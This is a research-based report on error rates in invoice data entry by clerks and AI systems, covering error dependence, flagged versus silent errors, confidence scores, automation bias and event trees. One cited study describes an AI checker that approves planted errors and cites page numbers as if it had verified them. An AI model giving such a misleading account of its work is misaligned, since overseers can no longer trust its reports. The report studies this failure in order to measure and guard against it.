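Patel and colleagues justify assuming that errors are independent by noting that the runs use different random seeds and sampling settings. This would make random slips vary from run to run, but a model that misunderstands a supplier's layout may misread it every time. They also assume that when models are wrong, they will rarely give the same answer. For two models and four options, they put the chance of a match at no more than one in three, but Kim and colleagues measured 60%. Patel and colleagues analyse correlated errors separately, but their headline figures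 depend on errors being independent.

The beta factor shows how much a small shared cause would change the result. If a tenth of the errors came from a cause that affects every run, 0.5% of fields would be wrong in every run. Five runs would leave about 1,170 wrong fields, and 13 runs would leave about 1,000, almost none of which further runs would remove.

The paper also reports a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability across three business uses, which is the ratio between the assumed 5% error rate and 3.4 errors per million. An office would need to check about 880,000 steps and find no errors to show such a low rate by counting, with the usual 95% confidence.

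### Combining readers that differ

Voting works better when the models make different errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose such models without first testing them on the task. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare the models' writing. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They subtracted the part of this saving that length and the mix of characters would explain.

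Pairs of models whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and what the answers meant. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors after controlling for writing patterns.

The researchers then chose groups of five models with diverse patterns. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. If a vote by ordinary models left 400 wrong fields, a similar improvement would leave about 360, which is useful but far smaller than the reduction independent errors would bring. The voting rule also left a question unanswered if no three models agreed, and in an office a clerk would have to handle those cases.

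Sending disagreements to people can achieve more. Yi (2026) used this design in *Double Triangle Annotation* to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page, and the software accepted every field on which they agreed. A person settled the rest by checking the page. A second pair of models and a second person did the same work separately, and a reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

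On a test page of about 380 fields, the four models had word error rates of 4.4% to 14.1%. Human correction reduced the error rates of the two pairs to 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final version had an error rate of 0.3%. The second pair also protected against human lapses, as the comparison revealed that one person had left a whole entry blank.

Yi estimates the risk of undetected errors by multiplying the models' error rates. For the first pair, 8.7% × 4.4% is about 0.4%, or one field in 250. The 8.7% and 4.4% are error rates for words, and a field often has several words, so the rate for fields is probably higher. Multiplying the estimates for both pairs gives about one undetected error in 27,000 fields. The test page had one undetected error in 380 fields, plus another error that reached the reviewer, who chose the wrong version.

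The undetected error was in the word "Taibout", which three of the four models and one of the people read as "Taitbout". Yi blames a line-break hyphen that looks like a faded letter. However, the word is part of an address, and Paris has a rue Taitbout, so the readers may have recognised a real street and supplied the missing letter. Either cause would affect both people and AI.

Yi later used the method to build a set of 13,595 fields, and the models agreed on more than 85% of them. People checked 60 of the agreed fields and found no errors. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the true error rate among agreed fields could still be as high as 5%, which would mean more than 500 wrong values. The set also left out pages on which the models often disagreed, where an office would most need to know whether it can trust agreement.

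### Clerks share causes too

Double entry by people also assumes that the two entries' errors are independent, but two clerks can misread the same bad handwriting, follow the same ambiguous instruction or repeat a mistake they both learned in training.

If two clerks erred independently at the pooled single-entry error rate of 0.29%, they would both be wrong on only one or two of the office's 200,000 fields. At the pooled double-entry rate of 0.14%, 280 fields would be wrong. On these figures, about 48% of errors remain after the second entry, which is close to THERP's level for high dependence. This probably overstates the dependence, because the two rates come from different studies and some of the remaining errors come from settling mismatches wrongly.

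Double entry did much better in the experiment with untrained students, leaving only about 3% as many errors as single entry, which is between zero and low dependence. Each student had typed both versions, so an analyst following the SPAR-H rules could easily have assumed complete dependence.

By contrast, a typist in the survey of Australian workplaces repeated 14 errors, roughly 40% of the errors in an average pass. The difference between 3% and 40% is a good reason to measure dependence in human work instead of assuming it is small.

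A person and an AI system may be a better pair than two people or two models, although the evidence is indirect. In the study of grid puzzles, human and AI success rates had correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. The correlations between AI models on the calculation problems were 0.40 to 0.65. The tasks and measures differ, so the office would have to test this on its own invoices.

### Estimating dependence from the office's own data

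To measure dependence, the office needs two sets of answers for the same fields and an adjudicated answer key. In the invented test of 12,000 fields, the clerks got 60 wrong, the AI system got 36 wrong, and both were wrong on ten. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on an average of 12,000 × 0.5% × 0.3%, or 0.18 fields. The ten shared errors are more than 50 times that number.

The AI system also got ten of the clerks' 60 errors wrong, or 17%. Given the system's overall error rate of 0.3%, THERP's formulas predict 5% at low dependence, 15% at moderate and 50% at high, so moderate dependence fits best. With only ten shared errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 28%, and the range would be wider if several of them came from the same invoice.

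The office should also count how often both sides gave the same wrong value, because comparing their values reveals an error only when they differ. Tieman and Markou divide the number of shared wrong answers by the number of occasions on which at least one side was wrong. Suppose both sides gave the same wrong value in six of the ten fields that both got wrong. At least one side was wrong on 86 fields, so the rate is 6 ÷ 86, or 7%, compared with about 0.1% if the errors were independent. If shared wrong values were equally frequent across all 200,000 fields, a comparison would miss about 100 errors.

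When errors cluster by supplier, the office can take each wrong invoice and check what share of that supplier's other invoices are also wrong. If 1% of all invoices are wrong but this share is 10.9%, the correlation between errors on the same supplier's invoices is (10.9% − 1%) ÷ (100% − 1%), or 0.1. The office can use this correlation to calculate the design effect.

THERP's dependence levels can roughly describe pairs of AI models, but the rules for choosing a level don't transfer well. Doing the same work a day later may help a tired clerk but makes no difference to an unchanged model. A shared base model, shared text recognition and shared instructions are more relevant, but nobody has established which THERP level each corresponds to.

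The formulas also work badly for models with very different error rates. If one model gets 1% of fields wrong and the other 0.1%, the better model can be wrong on at most a tenth of the weaker model's errors. THERP's formula for moderate dependence gives 14%, which is impossible. The office can avoid this by starting from the better model's errors and estimating how often the weaker model is also wrong on those fields.

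Until it has its own data, the office can use the dependence levels to see how much the assumption affects the estimate. If two models each get 0.2% of fields wrong, multiplying the rates gives an estimate of about one field in 200,000 that both get wrong. The estimate rises to 21 in 200,000 with low dependence and 200 in 200,000 with high dependence.

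## Errors that are flagged and errors that stay silent

An error is flagged if the worker, the AI system or an automatic check marks the output for review, as when a clerk pins a note to an invoice saying that the total is illegible. It is silent if the wrong output arrives with no sign that anything is amiss. An office can correct flagged errors before they do harm, so wrong payments depend mostly on the silent error rate:

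silent error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors flagged)

In the invented test of 600 invoices, the clerks got 0.5% of fields wrong and the AI system got 0.3% wrong. At those rates, the clerks would make 1,000 errors over the office's 200,000 fields and the system would make 600. If the clerks flag 80% of their errors and the system flags 30%, the clerks would leave 200 silent errors and the system 420.

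| | Clerks | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields | 1,000 (0.5%) | 600 (0.3%) |
| Errors flagged | 800 | 180 |
| Silent errors | 200 (0.1%) | 420 (0.21%) |
| False alarms | 3,200 | 220 |
| Fields to review | 4,000 | 400 |

A worker could flag every error by flagging every field, so the office also has to count false alarms, which are correct fields flagged for review. If each review takes a minute, reviewing the clerks' flags takes 60 hours longer than reviewing the system's, but the clerks leave 220 fewer silent errors. Counting only the time spent on reviews and later corrections, the clerks are the better choice if a silent error takes more than about 16 minutes to correct.

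The formula is accurate only if reviewers settle every flag correctly. If they got one flagged error in ten wrong, 80 of the clerks' flagged errors and 18 of the system's would remain, raising the totals to 280 for the clerks and 438 for the system.

A flag is also useless if people disbelieve it. Kelly and Boring include a case from November 1992 in which a radiation source stayed inside a patient for almost four days after a cancer treatment. The physician and three technologists knew that a monitor in the room was flashing an alarm, but they assumed it was faulty, reset it and sent the patient back to a nursing home. Nobody used the portable meter that would have shown whether the alarm was correct. The regulator's medical consultant judged that the radiation probably contributed to the patient's death. Staff who review thousands of false alarms a month have even more reason to assume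 that the next one is false.

Studies of data entry usually count wrong values in the finished data, so they reveal little about how often clerks query a doubtful document. An office can measure this by logging every query for a month and noting which were justified.

### How well people catch errors

People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them afterwards. Panko puts accuracy at 95% to 99% for simple mental work such as calculating or filling in spreadsheet cells, but people find a far lower percentage of existing errors.

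| Task | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, simple spelling errors | 81% |
| Proofreading, more complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Inspecting spreadsheets | 60% |
| Inspecting computer code alone | 20% to 40% |

The spreadsheet figure is an average over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and detection rates varied widely between errors. In one study, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the easiest, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but caught no more errors.

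Omissions are especially hard to find because nothing on the screen looks wrong when, for example, a delivery charge is missing. Familiar text is also easy to misread. Kelly and Boring's students read the phrase "Paris in the the spring", in which many people overlook the second "the". A clerk who has seen a supplier's name every week for years could miss a wrong letter in the same way.

People are also poor at estimating how many errors they leave behind. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, cite a 2024 Gartner survey in which 18% of finance staff made errors daily and 59% made several a month. At Panko's rate of 1% to 5%, anyone who does 100 calculations a day would make one to five errors daily. The tasks may not be comparable, but such a survey can only count errors that somebody noticed.

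### The value of a second person

THERP treats a second person's check as a chance to recover from an error. Bell and Swain tell analysts to first model every error as if it caused failure, and to consider recovery later. The analyst then multiplies the probability of the error by the probability that the checker misses it. Swain and Guttmann give nominal values for the probability of a miss in the 1983 edition of the handbook. The last column applies these values to the clerks' 1,000 wrong fields, before any flags.

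| Type of check | Chance of missing an error | Invoice equivalent | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with written materials | 0.1 | A supervisor works down a checklist | 100 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.2 | A supervisor looks the entry over | 200 |
| Special one-off check, with a reason to be alert | 0.05 | A check after a fraud warning | 50 |
| Check that requires active participation, such as measuring | 0.01 | A second clerk retypes the fields | 10 |
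| Second checker on a routine task | 0.5 | A manager countersigns after the supervisor | 500, if used alone |

These values have an error factor of 5. Bell and Swain explain that dividing and multiplying a value by this factor gives its 5th and 95th percentiles, so a routine check with a checklist might miss from 2% to 50% of errors.

For clerical work, the value of 0.1 looks too low. Panko's figures imply that people miss 19% to 80% of errors, although proofreaders and code inspectors often have no correct version to compare with. Barchard and Pace's students had the original sheets, but checking by eye still left about 88% as many errors as not checking. Double entry left about 3% as many, which is much closer to THERP's value for active participation. Producing an answer again seems to catch far more errors than looking at it.

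In *Check Mate*, a paper on checking in hazardous industries, Watson and Sides (2018) found little evidence that two-person checks work as well as organisations assume. At a British nuclear company, the checks had become a habit. Staff paid little attention, relied on someone else to spot any error and hesitated to challenge a senior colleague. The first person may also tell the second what to expect. A clerk who hands over an invoice and says "it's £540" makes it harder for the supervisor to notice that the amount on the page is £450.

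Hospitals have the same problem. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a study of nurses giving medicines. More than 90% complied with the rule that a second nurse must check certain drugs, but only 1% of administrations had an independent check. The researchers found no significant link between the mandatory checks and medication errors. This doesn't prove independent checks are useless, since the nurses hardly ever did one. In an invoice office, a supervisor's initials on every page would likewise be poor evidence that anyone compared the entries with the invoices.

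### Confidence scores

An AI system can flag doubtful answers by abstaining, for example by returning "illegible" instead of an amount, or by attaching a confidence score to each answer so that the office can send low-scoring answers to a clerk.

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers with a confidence score of 90% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

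A system can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose it gets 99.5% of 200,000 fields right and gives every field a score of 99.5%. The scores match its overall accuracy, but a clerk can't use them to find the 1,000 fields that need correcting.

The next table shows invented scores for the AI system with 600 wrong fields.

| Score | Average score | Fields | Wrong fields | Share wrong |
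|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 99.5% | 180,000 | 90 | 0.05% |
| 95% to 99% | 97% | 12,000 | 90 | 0.75% |
| 80% to 95% | 90% | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |
| Below 80% | 60% | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |

To measure calibration, the office takes the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each row, then averages the gaps, giving rows with more fields more weight. The result here is about one percentage point, but the gap is much larger in the bottom row, where the average score is 60% and 88% of the fields are right. The system's discrimination is about 0.90, counting ties within a row as half.

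The poor calibration in the bottom row does little harm, because the office can use the measured error rates instead of taking the scores at face value. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because if wrong fields were spread evenly over the four rows, no score threshold would separate them from the right ones.

### Choosing a threshold

Sending more fields to clerks reduces both silent errors and the system's coverage. For now, we assume in the table that the clerks resolve every referred field correctly.

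| Scores sent to a clerk | Coverage | False alarms | Silent errors | Error rate of accepted fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 600 | 0.30% |
| Below 80% | 99% | 1,760 | 360 | 0.18% |
| Below 95% | 96% | 7,580 | 180 | 0.09% |
| Below 99% | 90% | 19,490 | 90 | 0.05% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the system's error–coverage curve. A single accuracy figure is one point on that curve.

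Each step down the table costs more than the one before. The clerks review about eight fields for each error they find in the bottom group of scores, 33 in the next group and 133 in the one after that. A field is worth reviewing if:

chance that it is wrong × cost of a silent error > cost of a review

If a review takes one minute and a silent error causes an hour of extra work, the office should review fields with more than a 1.7% chance of being wrong. That means sending every field that scores below 95% to a clerk. For bank account numbers, a silent error might cause ten hours of extra work, and the cutoff would fall to about a 0.17% chance of error. Account numbers that score between 95% and 99% would then need review too, if they have the same error rates as other fields.

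If the threshold is 95%, and clerks miss a tenth of the 420 errors they receive and retype the 7,580 correct fields at the pooled single-entry error rate of 0.29%, they would leave 42 errors and introduce 22. The total would then be 244 errors, instead of the 180 that would remain if the clerks were perfect.

The office also has to check some of the fields with the highest scores, where errors are rarest and nobody else will look for them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of those fields are wrong, it would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors.

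### Whether AI confidence separates right from wrong

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing.

The 26 τ-bench tasks simulate airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The 165 GAIA tasks require web research, working with files and several steps of reasoning. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both tests. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than older ones.

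For an office, the τ-bench result is more encouraging because its tasks are closer to clerical work, but it has only 26 tasks, so an agent that rarely fails provides few failures to rank. The scores also apply to whole tasks, so 90% confidence in a finished invoice doesn't show which of the 20 fields is doubtful. Both calibration and discrimination were slightly worse on harder GAIA tasks, so the scores may be less reliable for the most difficult invoices.

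Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so higher is better. This measure could mislead on invoice fields. The system that gives every field a score of 99.5% would earn 0.995 out of 1, even though nobody could use its scores to find an error. An office should therefore ask for a separate measure of discrimination.

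Mistakes in the answer key also distort these measures, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, predictability improved for almost every agent, mostly because calibration improved.

In *Relational Deep Dive*, Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) flagged likely errors using a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of asking the model how sure it was. They trained small classifiers on the activations, using a small sample of labelled answers, to predict whether each extracted value was wrong. The system then sent doubtful values to stronger models or a person. On difficult collections of documents, up to 30% of table rows had errors at first, and correction brought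 the rate below 1%.

The final rate depends partly on whoever corrected the flagged values, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy alone. Chao and colleagues also count false alarms against the method and let the user trade them against missed errors. The method needs access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed commercial models rarely give. Its statistical guarantee about the share of errors detected may not hold if new documents look very different from the labelled sample. If a supplier introduces an unfamiliar layout, the office would need to label some of those invoices and test again.

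### People reviewing AI output

A good flagging system can make people less alert to the errors it doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid gave no prompt for a few events. On those events, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

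People may also accept a wrong answer that they would not have given on their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of them. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even for the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

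Reading a mammogram requires more judgement than comparing an amount with an invoice, so clerks might be less likely than the radiologists to accept wrong suggestions. They would also see wrong suggestions far less often. At an error rate of 0.3%, a clerk reviewing every field would see about 332 correct values for each wrong one, while the radiologists received a wrong suggestion for nearly one image in four.

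Review is still useful when clerks rely too much on the system. If the system makes 600 errors and an inattentive clerk catches half of them, 300 remain, compared with 1,000 for the clerks working alone. In the studies by Gartlehner and colleagues and by Neuse and colleagues, people correcting AI drafts also made fewer errors than people working by hand. The risk is that an office plans for a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and gets one who catches 50%, which would leave 300 silent errors instead of the expected 60.

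The office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the AI system's answers. If it plants 100 and the reviewers catch 70, the true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, since a reviewer who spots an impossible date may still accept a delivery date in place of an invoice date. The office also has to remove the planted errors before the payment run.

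### AI as the checker

Using AI to check the work of a person or another AI system would avoid some of the problems with human attention. Two tests of this approach, both using planted errors, had very different results.

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. They added deliberate errors to a spreadsheet of information that a researcher had extracted from ten planning policy documents. They changed publication dates and policy types, swapped columns, swapped rows and inserted random sentences. They then asked the model to compare the spreadsheet carefully with the documents.

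The model caught 2 of the 39 errors, or 5%. It noticed one of the ten wrong dates and one of the four random sentences, and described the other nine dates as correct. Swapping the rows and columns had put wrong text in 40 cells, and the model approved all of them, citing page numbers. A supervisor who saw those page numbers would reasonably have assumed that the model had compared the cells with those pages.

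When the team gave the AI the original spreadsheet, it suggested 53 changes, so it wasn't simply avoiding criticism. The researchers thought 12 of the changes might be useful. Many of the others proposed text that was already there.

The result is a warning about one way of using an old model. Stewart-Evans and colleagues deliberately kept the method simple and gave the model several long documents at once, with long instructions. Checking one field against one page is much easier, and newer models would probably do better at both tasks.

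In the paper that cites the Gartner survey, He and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and two financial ones on 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, that contained 4,123 errors. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had the best overall score. It found more errors than the human reviewers in all three categories, but most of its flags were false alarms.

| Type of error | Errors found by people | Errors found by GPT-4o | People's flags that were right | GPT-4o's flags that were right |
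|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date | 61% | 79% | 83% | 39% |
| Financial terms and rules | 45% | 52% | 85% | 43% |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 44% | 57% | 85% | 28% |

GPT-4o found about 65% of the errors and people found about 51%, weighted by how common each error type was. GPT-4o raised about 1.7 false alarms for each error it found, compared with 0.2 for people. Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025, was more selective than GPT-4o but found fewer errors than people in every category.

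Several features of the test make the comparison uncertain. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in finding the planted errors, because it wrote them and helped filter them before experts made the final selection. Reviewers had to name both the right sentence and the right type of error, so a reviewer who spotted a wrong figure but put it in the wrong category got no credit, even though that warning would be useful in an office. The human percentages are consistent with a sample of only 96 errors, so they may be imprecise. The models tested are also no longer current.

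The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, also depended on document length, falling from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words. Together with the spreadsheet test, this drop is a reason to give an AI checker one invoice at a time.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in the invoice office than in these documents, which had about four errors each. When a system makes fewer errors, a larger share of its checker's flags are false. Suppose an AI checker catches 65% of wrong fields and flags 1% of correct ones. With 600 wrong fields in 200,000, it would catch 390 errors and raise 1,994 false alarms, so only 16% of its flags would be right. If 10,000 fields were wrong, it would catch 6,500 errors and raise 1,900 false alarms, so 77% of its flags would be right.

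A checker that makes the same mistakes as the first system would catch fewer errors than its test score suggests, so the office should test it on errors the first system has made.

### Checks that don't rely on attention

Ordinary software can catch many errors without judgement, but the simplest checks catch the fewest. A format check tests whether a value has the right form, for example whether a date exists or an invoice number has eight digits. If an invoice says £450 and the clerk types £540, the check misses the error because £540 is also a valid amount. AI systems tend to produce well-formed values even when those values are wrong, so most of their errors would pass a format check.

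Other checks compare the value with something else.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the lines and tax and comparing the sum with the total | Most wrong amounts and missing lines | Errors that cancel out, and every field that isn't an amount |
| Testing the check digits in an international bank account number | All but about 1 in 97 random wrong numbers | A valid account number that belongs to someone else |
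| Looking up the supplier and purchase order | Invented suppliers, and amounts that differ from the order | The wrong one of two real suppliers |
| Searching for the value in the text of the invoice | Invented values and most mistyped ones | A value from the wrong place on the page |

An AI system could make the first check useless by adding up the lines itself and entering the result as the total. The office should require it to copy the total printed on the page, and have separate software add up the lines. A page reference from the AI system is useful only if other software confirms that the value is on that page. That software also has to convert formats, or it would raise a false alarm when the page has "28 March 2019" and the ledger has 2019-03-28.

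Checking an entry against its source won't reveal that the source is the wrong one. Kelly and Boring describe a radiation treatment in November 1991 in which a physicist picked up another patient's chart and entered its settings into the machine. The physicist and a doctor then checked the printout against the chart, and the two matched. They discovered the mistake only after treatment began, when an observer asked how long it would take. The doctor expected about 90 seconds, but the physicist said more than 400. An office can add a similar check by comparing each bill with the supplier's usual amount.

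The hypothetical test of 600 invoices shows how much the choice of checks can matter. Suppose the software rejects blank fields and searches for each copied value in a separate, accurate reading of the page. It would catch blanks, wrong digits and invented values, but miss wrong choices from a list and values copied from the wrong part of the page.

| Visible error | Clerks | AI system | Caught? |
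|---|---|---|---|
| Field left blank | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| Wrong digits or letters | 27 | 4 | Yes |
| Value that isn't on the page | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Wrong choice from a list | 15 | 7 | No |
| Value from elsewhere on the page | 6 | 14 | No |
| Silent errors left | 21 | 21 | |

The AI system started with 40% fewer errors than the clerks, but the same two checks leave each with 21 silent errors in 12,000 fields, or about 0.18%. To target the 14 misplaced values among the system's remaining errors, the office could check that each date or amount sits beside the right label. Comparing each cost code with the one the office normally uses for that supplier would help more with the clerks' errors.

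## How errors add up over a whole job

Entering an invoice is only part of the job. Somebody also has to look up the supplier, match the invoice to a purchase order, approve the amount and pay it, and a mistake at any of these steps can send money to the wrong place. The simplest estimate of the chance that a whole job goes right uses the same rule as the conversion from wrong fields to wrong invoices. If each of N steps independently goes right with probability p:

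chance that every step is right = pᴺ

At 99% per step, this chance falls below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps.

The formula is a poor guide to long jobs because it assumes that mistakes are never corrected and don't affect later steps. A clerk who picks the wrong supplier may notice when the purchase order doesn't match, and correct the mistake before the job ends. If nobody notices, later steps will also use the wrong bank account and payment terms.

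### Clean, contaminated and failed

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a simple model that allows for both possibilities. At any step, a job is clean, contaminated (it contains an uncorrected error) or failed beyond repair. A clean job becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated job recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. From one step to the next:

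clean = (1 − q) × clean + r × contaminated

contaminated = q × clean + (1 − r − b) × contaminated

failed = failed + b × contaminated

To illustrate the model, they set q at 3% and b at 5%. The table shows where jobs stand after 100 steps with those values.

| Chance of recovery per step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |
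| 50% | 73% | 4% | 23% |

The top row's 5% of clean jobs matches the pᴺ prediction. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, 58% of jobs end clean, although the worker makes new mistakes just as often. In this example, a 5% chance of recovery per step (second row) raises the share of clean jobs about as much as halving the error rate q to 1.5% with no recovery.

These probabilities are illustrations, not measurements. They show how much recovery could matter, but its actual effect depends on how often clerks or AI systems recover from errors. The contaminated column also matters for clerical work, because a job that ends in that state looks finished but contains an undetected error.

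### What happens after a mistake

There is fair evidence that AI agents do worse after an error. Wang and colleagues review several studies of this. In the one closest to a controlled experiment, researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models' accuracy on later steps fell. In another study, a coding agent running on GPT-4, now a very old model, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that drop, since they cause both the first failure and the next one.

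Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated two reasons for such a drop. They gave open models chains of up to eight steps, in which each result determined what to do next. On six-step chains, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 57% of steps right when given correct earlier results and 18% when it continued from its own.

Most of that loss came from carrying a wrong value forward. Under the original scoring, a step after a mistake could hardly count as right, because the model could not work out the expected value. The researchers then rescored each step by whether it correctly continued from the value the model had. By that measure, Llama did only about 15% worse after a mistake, and another small model about 32% worse, with wide uncertainty in both cases. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps, so these figures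 are weak evidence about the systems an office would buy today.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. In the runs with numbered steps, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the error. Often the new plan was still based on the false belief that had caused the problem.

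This is weaker evidence against recovery than it sounds, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out every run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and finished the job. An AI model also classified the runs, and no person has checked a sample of its work. Restarting from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, which may be the more useful finding for an office. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restart would have repeated it. For example, rerunning a batch of invoices won't help if the instructions name the wrong date field.

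Recovery also depends on how visible the error is. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that the agents they tested flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. They scored recovery by comparing each disrupted run with the same model's undisturbed runs, so that models weren't marked down for tasks they couldn't do anyway. An office could copy the method by planting a wrong supplier code midway through some test jobs and counting how many still end with the right entries.

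### Why a time horizon isn't an error rate

A popular measure of AI progress on long tasks is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers.

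A model with a 50% success horizon of 27 hours may almost never fail on an invoice that takes a clerk three minutes, but the horizon doesn't establish this. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, it would fail on about 13 of 10,000 three-minute invoices. If the odds of failure instead grew with the square root of the task's length, it would fail on about 413. Both assumptions give exactly 50% success at 27 hours.

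METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, not clerical ones. A model may fail a long one because it can't do a single difficult step, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often it misreads a digit. A pass or fail score for the whole task doesn't show how many fields were wrong or whether the model flagged them.

### Event trees for the invoice office

THERP analysts combine errors and checks with an event tree. Each branch splits into success and failure, with probabilities that depend on what happened earlier on the same path. Kelly and Boring explain that the analyst calculates the probability of each failure path, adds these up, and then changes the assumptions to see how they affect the result. They warn that people often misapply THERP by picking one value for the whole task without breaking it down.

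In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI agents without evidence that they fail independently. The human checks below therefore include an allowance for dependence.

The trees below compare three arrangements for the office's 200,000 fields. In the first, a clerk enters each invoice and a second clerk checks it by eye. In the second, an AI system enters it and ordinary software checks the result. In the third, a person reviews the AI system's entries without those software checks. The assumptions are:

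- The clerks get 0.5% of fields wrong and the AI system 0.3%, as in the invented test of 600 invoices.
- The clerks flag 20% of their errors and the AI system 30%. Both figures are guesses.
- A checker working independently would miss 30% of errors. For the second clerk, moderate dependence raises this to 40%.
- For the person reviewing AI output, high dependence raises it to 65%, to allow for people's tendency to accept AI answers.
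- The software rejects blanks and searches for each copied value in the invoice text. It misses 58% of the AI system's errors, as in the invented test.

This is the tree for the clerks:

```
200,000 fields
├── right: 199,000
└── wrong: 1,000 (0.5%)
    ├── flagged: 200 (20%)
    └── not flagged: 800 (80%)
        ├── caught by the second clerk: 480 (60%)
        └── missed: 320 (40%)  = silent errors
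```

The other two trees have the same shape. Pan and colleagues count an AI system as reliable when it stops and asks for help, and here too a flagged error ends on a success path.

| | Clerk and second clerk | AI and software checks | AI and human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when entered | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Flagged | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Caught by the later check | 480 | 175 | 147 |
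| Silent errors per 10,000 invoices | 320 | 245 | 273 |

On these assumptions, the AI system with software checks leaves the fewest silent errors, but the comparison depends as much on the checks as on who enters the data. In the invented test, the same software missed only 35% of the clerks' errors. Adding it to the clerks' process would cut their silent errors from 320 to about 112, if the second clerk still missed 40% of the remaining errors. Using both the software and the human reviewer with the AI system would leave about 159.

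The trees also leave out the branch where a checker "corrects" a field that was already right. If this happened to one correct field in 2,000, it would add about 100 errors to each arrangement with a human checker. The AI system with software checks would then have far fewer errors than those arrangements.

### Weighting errors by severity

A misspelt street name and a wrong bank account each count as one silent error, but the office would care far more about the wrong account. Bell and Swain account for consequences by deciding which errors make the whole system fail. In their worked example, reactor operators responding to a coolant leak can make 27 errors. The systems analyst counted nine as contributing to failure and 16 as harmless to the outcome, and set two aside for separate study.

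An office needs to measure the severity of errors that are neither harmless nor disastrous. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The office can measure severity by the time needed to correct an error. Suppose a minor error takes six minutes and a serious one, such as a wrong account or amount, takes ten hours. In the invented test, a tenth of the clerks' errors were serious, compared with a third of the AI system's. If the checks catch serious and minor errors equally often, accounting for severity changes the ranking of the clerks and the AI system.

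| | Clerk and second clerk | AI and software checks | AI and human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor silent errors | 288 | 163 | 182 |
| Serious silent errors | 32 | 82 | 91 |
| Hours to put them right | about 350 | about 830 | about 930 |

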